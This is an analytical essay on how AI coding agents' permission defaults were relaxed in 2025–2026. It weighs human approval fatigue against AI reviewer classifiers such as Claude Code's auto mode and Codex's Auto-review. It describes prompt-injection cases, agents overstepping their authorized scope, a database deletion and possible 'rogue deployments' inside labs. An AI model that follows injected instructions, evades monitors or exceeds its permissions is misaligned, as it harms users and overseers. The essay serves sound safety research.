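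OpenClaw had some safeguards, such as ignoring strangers by default until its owner approved them. But it ran the owner's tasks directly on the computer, and sandboxing was optional. The project's documentation warned of prompt injection and said that no setup was perfectly secure. People were drawn to OpenClaw because it could get everyday things done, which required broad access.

Of all the steps, this one most clearly had usefulness as its only justification. The earlier steps gave little evidence that this combination was safe. An agent that works well in a project folder without a network connection may do badly in an inbox, where anyone can send it instructions. In 2024 Anthropic had advised developers to keep computer use away from sensitive data, but OpenClaw's users deliberately connected it to theirs. Some kept it on a separate machine, but it still needed their accounts to be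 of much use.

It also weakened the companies' control over how quickly restrictions were loosened. A company can keep a cautious default in its own product while somebody else connects its model to all of a person's accounts and files. Zvi Mowshowitz had made much the same point about GPT-4's API in 2023, and by 2026 the models were far better at using whatever access they got.

### An AI reviewer takes over the prompts

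In spring 2026 the two companies gave a new kind of reason. Both said that their existing safeguard, human sign-off, was working badly.

Trębacz and colleagues explained in April that OpenAI had added Auto-review to Codex because frequent approval prompts frustrated people, who responded in ways that created new risks. Some switched to full access, and others approved commands they didn't fully understand. Others wrote rules that let Codex run whole classes of commands outside the sandbox. A sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run almost anything, and one person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself in yolo mode. Anthropic had launched auto mode on March 24 for similar reasons, reporting that users accepted 93% of prompts.

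This time the companies had evidence from the previous step about the restriction they were about to relax. But it showed that a safeguard had failed, not that agents had become safe enough to do without it. The companies could have responded by asking fewer, more important questions or by tightening the sandbox. Instead, they put an AI reviewer in the person's place, so the case for the change depends on how good the reviewer is.

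Both companies tested that before release. OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted, and 99.3% of cases in three categories of prompt-injection attack. Trębacz and colleagues reported that people could mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and did not expect such a system ever to offer firm guarantees.

Another of their reasons is weaker. They wrote that Auto-review already accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app within OpenAI, that its share was growing, and that this gave them "increasing confidence" in offering it more widely. Growing use shows that colleagues find the feature convenient, and perhaps that nothing terrible has happened yet, but a drift in the accepted level of autonomy would produce the same growth.

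Anthropic moved auto mode from an experiment to the default in less than five months. It began in March as a research preview for one type of subscription, became available to everyone on July 10, and became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on August 14. Anthropic justified the August change with directly relevant evidence from tests comparing the classifier to ordinary users' approvals. It also argued that auto mode was useful, because users at business customers that adopted it completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) and newer models could work for hours without interruption.

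In the announcement, Anthropic claims to be safer than a competitor. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model using Codex's Auto-review. Anthropic noted that OpenAI had since updated Auto-review, which could change the result. If companies compete on figures like these, commercial pressure might strengthen safeguards rather than weaken them, although each company will prefer the tests on which it does well.

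On October 22 Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, an extension with less published support than the previous one. Anthropic said it had used the earlier findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the data it published were about Claude Code. A programmer working in a folder with version control can undo many mistakes, but someone who asks Claude to deal with their messages or documents may not be able to, and the coding tests don't show how well the reviewer protects that person.

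### The defaults in late 2026

By late November 2026, ordinary interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Claude could read files and make most edits within the working directory without review, while a classifier checked most other actions. Sessions still started in Manual mode for organizations using Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

OpenAI relied more on human approval. In September it recommended the "Ask for approval" setting for most tasks, which let Codex edit files and run routine commands within the workspace on its own but made it ask before using the internet or working outside the workspace. People using the desktop app had to enable Auto-review or full access in the settings before either appeared in the menu. Until August, Claude Code's default was to ask a person to approve each routine command, but neither company's default does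 so now.

Anthropic added safeguards during the same months. In March the classifier had more than twenty rules for blocking actions, and by late November Anthropic's documentation listed over forty kinds of blocked action. Later versions of Claude Code stopped Claude from scanning neighboring containers, for example, and from reaching the internet through a hidden tunnel. Anthropic also made Manual mode the default for unattended runs, some of which could previously have started in auto mode. In an unattended run in Manual mode, the program refuses any action that needs approval.

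It also loosened at least one rule. In March the classifier blocked Claude from pushing code directly to a project's main branch, the version that everyone else builds on. By late November it allowed such pushes by default, as long as the content didn't break another rule. This is a small change in a very long list.

Codex became stricter in August. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) explains that the Linux sandbox began to refuse access whenever it could not determine whether its rules allowed it. Previously, it had let some of these requests through. The version released on August 7 also stopped Codex from using credentials in projects the user had not marked as trusted. However, OpenAI retired the "untrusted" approval policy, under which Codex had run only known-safe read operations without asking, and that change looks more like loosening when taken alone.

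Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the aim should be a future in which people can trust agents with the same permissions as employees, and that "we do not live in that future today". They titled the passage "Oversight in the Far Future", but added in a footnote that the far future might arrive "as soon as late-2026".

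## How much autonomy do people now grant, and does it grow with experience?

Companies set the defaults, but users can change them. The best public evidence of what users choose is Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which found that people who had used Claude Code more gave it more freedom. It is less certain that those people became more permissive over time, because the heaviest users may have been the most permissive from the start.

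### Two partial views

Anthropic analyzed millions of interactions from two sources. The first was Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, so the researchers could link one person's sessions and follow each from beginning to end, including how long Claude worked, when it stopped and when somebody interrupted it. But nearly all of that work is programming, where people can check a result by running the code.

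The second source was Anthropic's public API, which thousands of customers use to build Claude into their own agents. It covers many more kinds of work, but Anthropic sees only individual tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) and the text surrounding them. Anthropic can't reliably join these calls into sessions. It also can't tell whether a customer's employee checks the work afterwards, or whether a financial trade is real or part of a test.

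Data from Claude Code therefore shows how programmers behave over time, while data from the API shows what many kinds of agent do at one moment. Neither can show whether a bank, for example, gives its agents more freedom after a year. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the conversations instead of reading them themselves. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications against internal data where it could.

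### Longer turns, but only at the extreme

People with 750 sessions use full auto-approve in over 40% of sessions, roughly double the rate among new users. They also interrupt Claude more often than new users do, in about 9% of turns. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic also reported that Claude Code was working on its own for longer, though this is true of only a very small share of turns. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January. A typical session has about four turns, so a turn this long occurs roughly once in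 250 sessions.

Turn length is also an imperfect measure of autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. A faster model finishes sooner, and so does one that starts several helper agents at once, even though more work then happens unsupervised. More ambitious tasks make turns longer. Turn length is also a poor measure of danger. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds, while an agent that works for 45 minutes in a good sandbox may be unable to damage anything outside it.

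The rise to 9% is a little less reassuring in light of the reasons people gave for interrupting Anthropic's software, which Claude classified in a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Others had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. These people are clearly paying attention, but they are mostly watching for bad work. They can notice that an agent has misunderstood the assignment and still miss a command that will delete the wrong folder.

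Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic regards these stops as a form of oversight, though it warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments. They are a reasonable basis for giving an agent more autonomy, but they help least when the agent has misjudged what an action will affect, because then it has no reason to ask.

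### Did people change, or did the users?

The auto-approve curve compares people at different points in their use of Claude Code. It could rise because individuals changed their habits, or because the people still using it after 750 sessions differ from those who quit.

Suppose that nobody ever changes. Of 1,000 new users, 200 always use full auto-approve and 800 never do, which gives the 20% that Anthropic found among new users. If 32 of the first group and 48 of the second carry on to 750 sessions, then among those who remain the share is

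32 / (32 + 48) = 40%.

In this example, 16% of the bold users and 6% of the cautious ones last that long. Such a difference is plausible, since approving every command is tedious and may put people off.

The dates are another reason to suspect selection. The chart covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it on February 18, 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in those five months averaged nearly five a day. New users in general would probably not behave like these very heavy users, even with the same practice. Anthropic could largely settle the question by charting only the people who eventually reached 750 sessions, starting from their first session.

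An influx of new users can also hide a change in people's habits. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and new users grant less autonomy. Anthropic suggests that the longest turns became shorter partly for this reason and partly because people returned from the holidays to more tightly defined work. These turns could have become shorter even if no one became more careful, so the drop doesn't show that people started restricting Claude again. Experienced users may also have been giving Claude longer jobs even though the median stayed flat.

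Settings files give better evidence that individuals loosen their own controls. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Only 5% had a rule allowing any shell command, but another 43% had rules allowing interpreters such as Python, which permit nearly as much. People have to write these rules by hand, so each one reflects a decision. New users have had less time to write them, so an influx of new users would have slowed the growth.

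A rule also stays in force after the user forgets why they wrote it. Someone who allows Python in a test project may still be allowing it months later while working on something valuable. The accepted level of autonomy can rise this way without anyone reviewing the evidence again. This can also happen with the 62% of users who had at some point used bypassPermissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, although that figure includes people who did so once and regretted it. Auto mode now ignores the broadest of these rules, which restores some control, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

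A new chart of auto-approve against experience would be hard to interpret because auto mode is now the default in Claude Code, so a beginner who has never touched the settings has already handed over most approvals. This makes new users look more trusting, whereas the earlier defaults may have made them look more cautious than they were.

### Does skill explain it?

Practice can make people more competent as well as more relaxed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions that about 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated how much each person appeared to know about their task, which is different from experience with Claude Code. An accountant who specifies exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert at that task, even if they have never programmed.

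A novice's prompt set off about five actions, and an expert's about twelve. Part of that gap comes from the kinds of work experts do. After adjusting for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with about 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that comes to roughly 40% more, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

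Experts also got better results. By the strictest measure, which required evidence such as passing tests or committed code, novices succeeded in 15% of sessions and people rated intermediate or above in 28–33%. It would be odd to call it drift when people who know their subject give an agent more to do per instruction and get better results. But the number of actions per prompt doesn't show how many of them a person approved, and an expert may have approved all twelve actions. Passing tests are evidence that the agent did the job, but they don't show whether it also changed things it should have left alone.

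People made about 70% of the planning decisions in an average session, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. That split seems sensible, and it keeps people in charge of the purpose of the work. It gives them less control over side effects, because decisions about how to do the work include which command to run and which credential to use.

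The work also changed. Fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions between October and April, while operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, grew from 14% to 21%. Even at a constant auto-approve rate, this shift would have meant more unsupervised work on running systems. These figures exclude non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity and which presumably has less supervision.

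### Deployment overhang

Anthropic concluded from three pieces of evidence in a February 2026 study that there was a significant "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in practice. If so, the rise in auto-approve looks more like people catching up with the technology than carelessness.

The longest turns grew steadily, without jumping when a new model came out. If turn length had depended only on the models' abilities, it should have jumped with each release. The steady growth is decent evidence that other things mattered, such as trust, the product's design and the tasks people tried. It doesn't show that the models had a lot of unused ability, because people adopt new models gradually and improvements to the product can also lengthen turns.

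Anthropic then compared its figures with an estimate by METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do. METR found that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete software tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The 99.9th-percentile turn with Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. METR measured how long the work would take a person, while Anthropic measured how long Claude ran, so there is no gap if Claude can do five hours of human work in 42 minutes. Even if the figures were comparable, a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length wouldn't show that people should leave the model unsupervised for that long.

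The third piece of evidence, from Anthropic's own staff, is the most persuasive because it shows what happened as people intervened less. From August to December 2025, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so the extra freedom evidently didn't lead to more failed work. But new models appeared during those months, and if Claude simply got better and its users noticed, use was keeping pace with ability and there was no overhang. The two figures cover slightly different sessions, since interventions were averaged over all of them and success was measured only on the hardest tasks. Anthropic's employees also know the tool unusually well.

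The evidence makes it plausible that Claude could have finished more work without help. It is much weaker evidence that Claude could have done so safely, because an agent that completes a task by using a password it should not have touched still counts as a success. The word "overhang" also makes unused capability sound like waste, when some of it may be a safety margin, like a bridge's capacity to carry more than its normal traffic. Even a real overhang wouldn't explain why people were closing it, since they might grant more autonomy out of habit and happen to reach an acceptable level.

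### How much supervision is left?

In a random sample of 998,481 API tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or a requirement for human approval. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

The figure for human involvement is an upper bound. Anthropic checked the classifications and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, for instance because the agent was moderating messages that people had written. So at least a quarter of the calls probably had nobody involved. The 80% includes any agent with at least one safeguard, however weak.

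Irreversible actions were 0.8% of the sample, but that is still about 8,000 calls. Whether an action can be undone may also depend on things that aren't visible in the tool call. A deleted database can be recovered if there is a separate backup, which the agent at PocketOS had no way of guaranteeing. Anthropic also sampled individual tool calls, so the averages mostly describe agents that take many small actions. A coding agent that makes 300 small edits counts 300 times, while an agent that makes one payment counts once, and nearly half of all the calls were for software engineering.

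People also supervise AI less as the work gets harder. They appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that experienced users, who grant more freedom, may bring more complex tasks. The second explanation is a guess, because Anthropic can't see how experienced its API users are. The first is about effort and doesn't suggest that complex tasks need less supervision. If people were relaxing oversight where they had evidence of low risk, we would expect oversight to depend more on risk than on the number of steps.

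People appear to grant less autonomy in at least some sensitive areas, which fits what Salerno and colleagues heard in their interviews. Claude also scored the risk and autonomy of the actions from 1 to 10, and Anthropic found few kinds of action that were high on both. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7 and 7.6. Agents trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, which seems low. Many of the riskiest actions seemed to be security tests.

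These measurements all come from Anthropic, which makes the product and earns more when people use Claude for more work. It used the study to argue that governments should not require human approval of every action, which it said would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That argument may well be right, and the company published caveats that weaken its headline numbers. But Anthropic chose which measures to report, a Claude model made the judgments, and no outsider can link the sessions to check those judgments.

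### What organizations report

For businesses outside software development, most of the evidence comes from surveys. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, published in October. Of these, 70% said AI in their organization now handles decisions and actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, and 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Illumio published the survey and that respondents came from ten markets. Illumio sells network segmentation, which limits what one computer system can reach from another.

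The 70% in the first result includes any company that has stopped requiring approval for even one minor kind of decision, so it doesn't show that 70% of organizations generally let agents act without sign-off. The comparison also relies on managers' memories of the year before. When Illumio asked about particular powers, the numbers were much lower: 32% were comfortable with AI running security investigations without human review, 29% with unsupervised code deployment and 26% with AI granting or revoking access.

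Even so, if 70% of the organizations had handed over decisions and 51% could not audit every action, then both were true of at least 21%. Those organizations would struggle to learn from experience, because an agent may be doing things they never hear about. Many seemed unaware of the problem, since 84% said, in answer to a vaguer question, that they had visibility into how AI systems access their data and systems.

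Two other answers bear on why the controls loosened: 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards, and 56% were willing to accept more cyber risk than twelve months earlier. Managers who had learned that agents were safer than they feared would not need to accept more risk, so this willingness isn't a justified response to evidence about safety. It might still be a sensible trade if the benefits have grown faster than the danger. But it looks more like drift under commercial pressure, and the managers seem partly aware of it, which is unusual for drift.

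Over the past year, 76% of the organizations had at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign. At 26%, an agent or tool connected to systems without security approval, and at 24%, AI produced or triggered an unauthorized action. At least 46% must therefore have both had an issue or warning sign and delegated more than they had a year earlier. They may not have ignored the warnings, since the delegation may have come first and some may have tightened other controls. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara told Zorz that organizations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

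Illumio has a commercial interest in concluding that companies need stronger boundaries around AI, and other vendors' surveys also tend to find a shortage of the kinds of products those vendors sell. Sugue (2026) reports in *SailPoint warns of 40-to-1 gap in AI agent security* that 79% of enterprises run agents in production and only 2% have identity security tools designed for them. SailPoint, an identity security company, announced these figures alongside updates to its products. Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents, found with a research firm that 94% of IT and security leaders were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% limited agents' access in this way. According to TechInformed, that survey had 202 respondents, and 65% reported that an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorized access.

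The surveys' results also differ on basic facts. ASIS International's *5 Survey Takeaways About Agentic AI Risk Management* covers a March 2026 study by the Ponemon Institute in which 38% of respondents had fully or partly adopted agents, about half SailPoint's figure. Darktrace, another security company, found that only 14% of security professionals let AI take independent action in their security operations, while 70% let it act only with human approval. These figures appear to come from the survey for Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), whose 1,540 respondents answered in October and November 2025, so some of the difference from Illumio's results may reflect real change over a year. Among executives, the 14% figure was 18%, which suggests that managers' answers about autonomy can differ from those of the people doing the work.

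Survey estimates of AI autonomy depend heavily on what counts as AI. In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with over $500 million in revenue, 54–59% said their AI could act within defined rules without routine review or complete whole processes without human approval (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). The survey's categories of AI included predictive analytics and robotic process automation, which often means scripts that copy data from one program to another. Companies ran such scripts without supervision long before they had AI agents.

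Surveys like these can't establish how many companies let agents act alone, or how fast the number is growing. They are better at revealing contrasts within one group's answers, such as the 84% who claim visibility and the 49% who claim it for every action, because exaggeration by the sponsor is less likely to produce such a gap. They can also show that caution hasn't disappeared. *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that most of the 250 senior security professionals surveyed for the security company Apono in December 2025 were slowing their agent projects because of the risk. A company may well slow its agent projects and still stop asking for approval in the ones it already has.

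### Inside the AI companies

The companies that build AI models have the most experience with them and often use versions that nobody else has. Internal deployment, their use of their own AI systems, might therefore show where everyone else is heading. Anthropic has made auto mode the default for all Claude Code use by its staff. The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that, by Google's figures, AI generated 25% of the company's new code in October 2024, 50% by the fall of 2025 and 75% in 2026. Google says its developers review that code, so the increase does not necessarily mean that any of it goes into use without human review.

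A figure from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, comes closer to measuring autonomy. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, the laboratory reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. AI handled the other 12% or so without such help, though a person may have reviewed those changes before they took effect. People were therefore still involved in most code changes, even at a leading laboratory with a strong incentive to automate. Without a comparable figure from an earlier year, we can't tell whether their involvement is declining.

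METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", but not to make them highly robust. In a rogue deployment, agents run without human knowledge or permission.

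## Did human approval catch dangerous actions before it was reduced?

How much safety people lose by turning on auto-approve depends on how many bad actions they were stopping at the prompt. They did stop some. Anthropic collected 52 real cases of Claude going further than its user wanted, partly from sessions in which an employee had refused the action. But in experiments that mixed dangerous or unauthorized requests with ordinary ones, people approved between a quarter and almost nine-tenths of the dangerous or unauthorized requests, depending on the experiment. Researchers didn't observe developers protecting their own work in any of these experiments, so the true rate is unknown.

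### Approval fatigue and automation complacency

Approval fatigue sets in because checking a request takes effort and almost never reveals a problem. Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permission requests in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the real share is probably higher because the answers were self-reported. One interviewee who read the requests called it exhausting.

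People had similar trouble supervising machines long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a job often leaves a person watching for rare failures, which people do badly. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later reviewed research on automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine too little because it usually works. People are especially prone to it when they have other tasks to attend to, as a developer waiting for an agent usually does.

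Security researchers found much the same with software prompts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which few phone users paid attention to permission screens when installing an app, and people accepted consent dialogs because they looked familiar. AI companies could have expected people to tire of approval prompts.

Fatigue comes from the number of requests, so asking less often should help. Reviewers also become complacent when the agent has a good record, and this may get worse as agents improve. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous and the reviewer misses 40% of the dangerous ones. Out of 10,000 requests, 40 dangerous ones get through. If a better agent makes only one dangerous request in 1,000 and the reviewer, seeing so few, now misses 90%, nine get through, even though the reviewer catches only one in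 ten. With such an agent, a year without incidents is little evidence of whether the reviewer was catching dangerous requests.

Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving their agents' actions. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing that the stakes are high is apparently not enough to ensure close review either. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could injure someone, reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

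### What a 93% approval rate can show

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. These rates alone don't prove that people had stopped checking what they approved.

Suppose 20 of every 10,000 requests are dangerous, and a reviewer refuses requests only because of danger. If m is the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer misses, then

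approval rate = 99.8% + 0.2% × m.

In this example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of requests, only 0.2 percentage points less than someone who approved everything without reading it. Real users refused 3% to 7% of requests, far more than 0.2%, presumably because they also rejected commands that were pointless or took the wrong approach. The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because it could come from habit, from a better agent that proposed fewer bad commands, or from a change in who was using the product.

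Anthropic acknowledged that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, but thought such a high approval rate suggested that many people were clicking by reflex. When Claude presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time, so people evidently do push back when they have something to think about. But a plan is easier to disagree with than a command, because someone may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different design, while they have little reason to object to a request to run the tests. Finding out what people miss would require showing them dangerous requests and counting how many they approve.

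### How many dangerous requests do people stop?

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

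The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline looks like approval fatigue, although people who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so shorter sessions alone would not have made them good reviewers.

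The testers worked in an environment made for the study and had nothing of their own to lose. An engineer responsible for a live database would probably be more careful. However, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and many real ones are harder to recognize. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that prompts fail badly with people who have little at stake, but weaker evidence about careful engineers protecting their own systems.

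The claim that people miss about a third of risky commands comes from a browser game on a developer's website. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, and about 34% of the commands are threats. The game's creator analyzed over 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. The creator says that it is not an academic study and that threats are much rarer in real work.

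The game is more useful for seeing which threats people overlook. Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer, but 35% of the commands that went outside the task, for instance to read stored credentials. They most often missed "npm run analyze", which 64.7% approved. It looks like routine analysis, but it runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. In the game, that script sent data to an outside address, and players could have read it in the log just above the prompt. Players also refused some harmless commands, including 45% of requests to delete old build output, which developers do all the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

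An ordinary-looking request can also complete an action the user has forbidden. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A prompt injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and tool are allowed and the file name is unremarkable, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem. In scenarios of this general kind, volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests.

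Most of these tests concern programmers or technical commands. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied people outside the software industry. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands, and seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on every action approved 96 of 238 such actions, or 40.3%. Not all of those approvals were mistakes. Thirty participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which a real traveler might welcome. Excluding that action, they approved 66 of 204, or about 32%. But 12 let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet, and 12 let it read their recent bank transactions.

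| Test | Reviewers | Requests they should have refused | Share they approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 86.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 55.0% |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 40.3% |
| scalex.dev | Players in over 40,000 game runs | About a third | About a third |

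People did worst in the experiment where bad requests were rarest, as research on complacency would predict. The four experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity was the cause, but it still affects how well their results apply outside the experiments. In three of them, at least a third of the requests were bad, and anyone who notices that will stay suspicious. A developer at work may see hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one.

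Reports of actual damage also suggest that users often never see an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had enabled automatic approval. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that didn't explain what the command would do to their files. Some reports fell into both groups. These reports can't show how often a prompt prevented damage, because people file them only after something goes wrong.

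### Auto mode in a worked example

The classifier in auto mode reads the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use those explanations to get an action approved. In Anthropic's original tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents and let through 17% of the 52 real actions that had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "Clean up the PR", for example, has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the history of a shared project.

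Now suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous.

- With no check, all 20 go ahead.
- With auto mode, 17% of 20 is 3.4, so three or four go ahead. Auto mode also wrongly blocks about 40 of the 9,980 harmless actions.
- With a person who misses a share m of the dangerous actions, 20m go ahead.

The person does better only if they miss fewer than 17% of the 20 dangerous actions, letting through fewer than 3.4 on average. At the testers' miss rate of 86.4%, about 17 would get through. With the conventional prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested, 11 would, and at the game players' rate, about seven. The players did miss fewer than 17% of the most obviously destructive commands. Combining results from different tests gives only a rough comparison, but the gap is wide enough that ordinary approval would probably do worse in most of these settings.

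The figure for auto mode is also uncertain. It missed nine of the 52 cases (17%), which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. In the example, auto mode would let through about two to six dangerous actions. This calculation assumes the 52 cases were a random sample, but they came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out overreaching that nobody noticed, so it can't show how often employees caught such actions.

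Other tests produced much higher miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the goal was clear but its limits weren't. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because 36.8% of all the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. But even among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 31.9% of those that were permitted. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they consider their workload harder.

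Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran tasks from the same set on newer software in November for *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. The automated checks approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions at a significantly different rate from permitted ones. The main problem was missing information, as 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read, such as a rule to delete only the user's own files.

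A human approver has the best chance of beating auto mode on tasks like these, because the user often knows the missing rule. If auto mode lets through 81% of the bad actions, a fairly inattentive person could do better, provided the approval prompt showed whose files the agent was about to delete. But neither team tested people on the same requests.

Auto mode has improved since March, though nobody has publicly repeated the test on the original 52 cases. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking it with artificial examples. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating that as the rate in normal use. It also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly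 asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is limited because a model graded the harm and people chose their own modes, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier things.

Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it still missed 11% of the commands in the tester study, and he wants more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection. His example is a malicious software package with instructions that tell the agent to download some files before running the tests, when the download itself is the attack. He doesn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent that, since fetching files before a test is normal.

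### Replace the check or repair it?

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". For people who had already turned off their prompts, auto mode reduces the number of dangerous actions in the example from 20 to three or four. That is a large gain, as long as they don't respond by giving the agent riskier work. For someone who reads every request, switching to auto mode may make things worse.

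The case for replacing step-by-step approval is that few people read the prompts carefully, and that the prompts push everyone else towards settings with no check at all. This is a strong case for preferring auto mode to what users were doing in 2026, but comparing auto mode with no check assumes that users were bound to abandon approval prompts. The prompts they abandoned interrupted them constantly and gave them little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Releasing auto mode may still have been right, because by then users needed protection from what they were doing, but it was being compared with a check that had already stopped working.

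When auto mode launched in March, the 93% was the main published figure against human approval. Anthropic didn't publish the tester study until August 7, so the decision to make auto mode the default has much better support than the launch did.

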